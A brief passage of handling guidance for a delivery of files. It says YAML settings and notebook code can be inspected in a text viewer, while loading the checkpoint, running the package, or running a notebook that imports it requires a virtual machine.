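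For this delivery, a text viewer is enough to check the YAML settings and read the notebook's code. Loading or running the checkpoint or the package requires the virtual machine. So does running the notebook if it imports the package, because the import runs the package's code.
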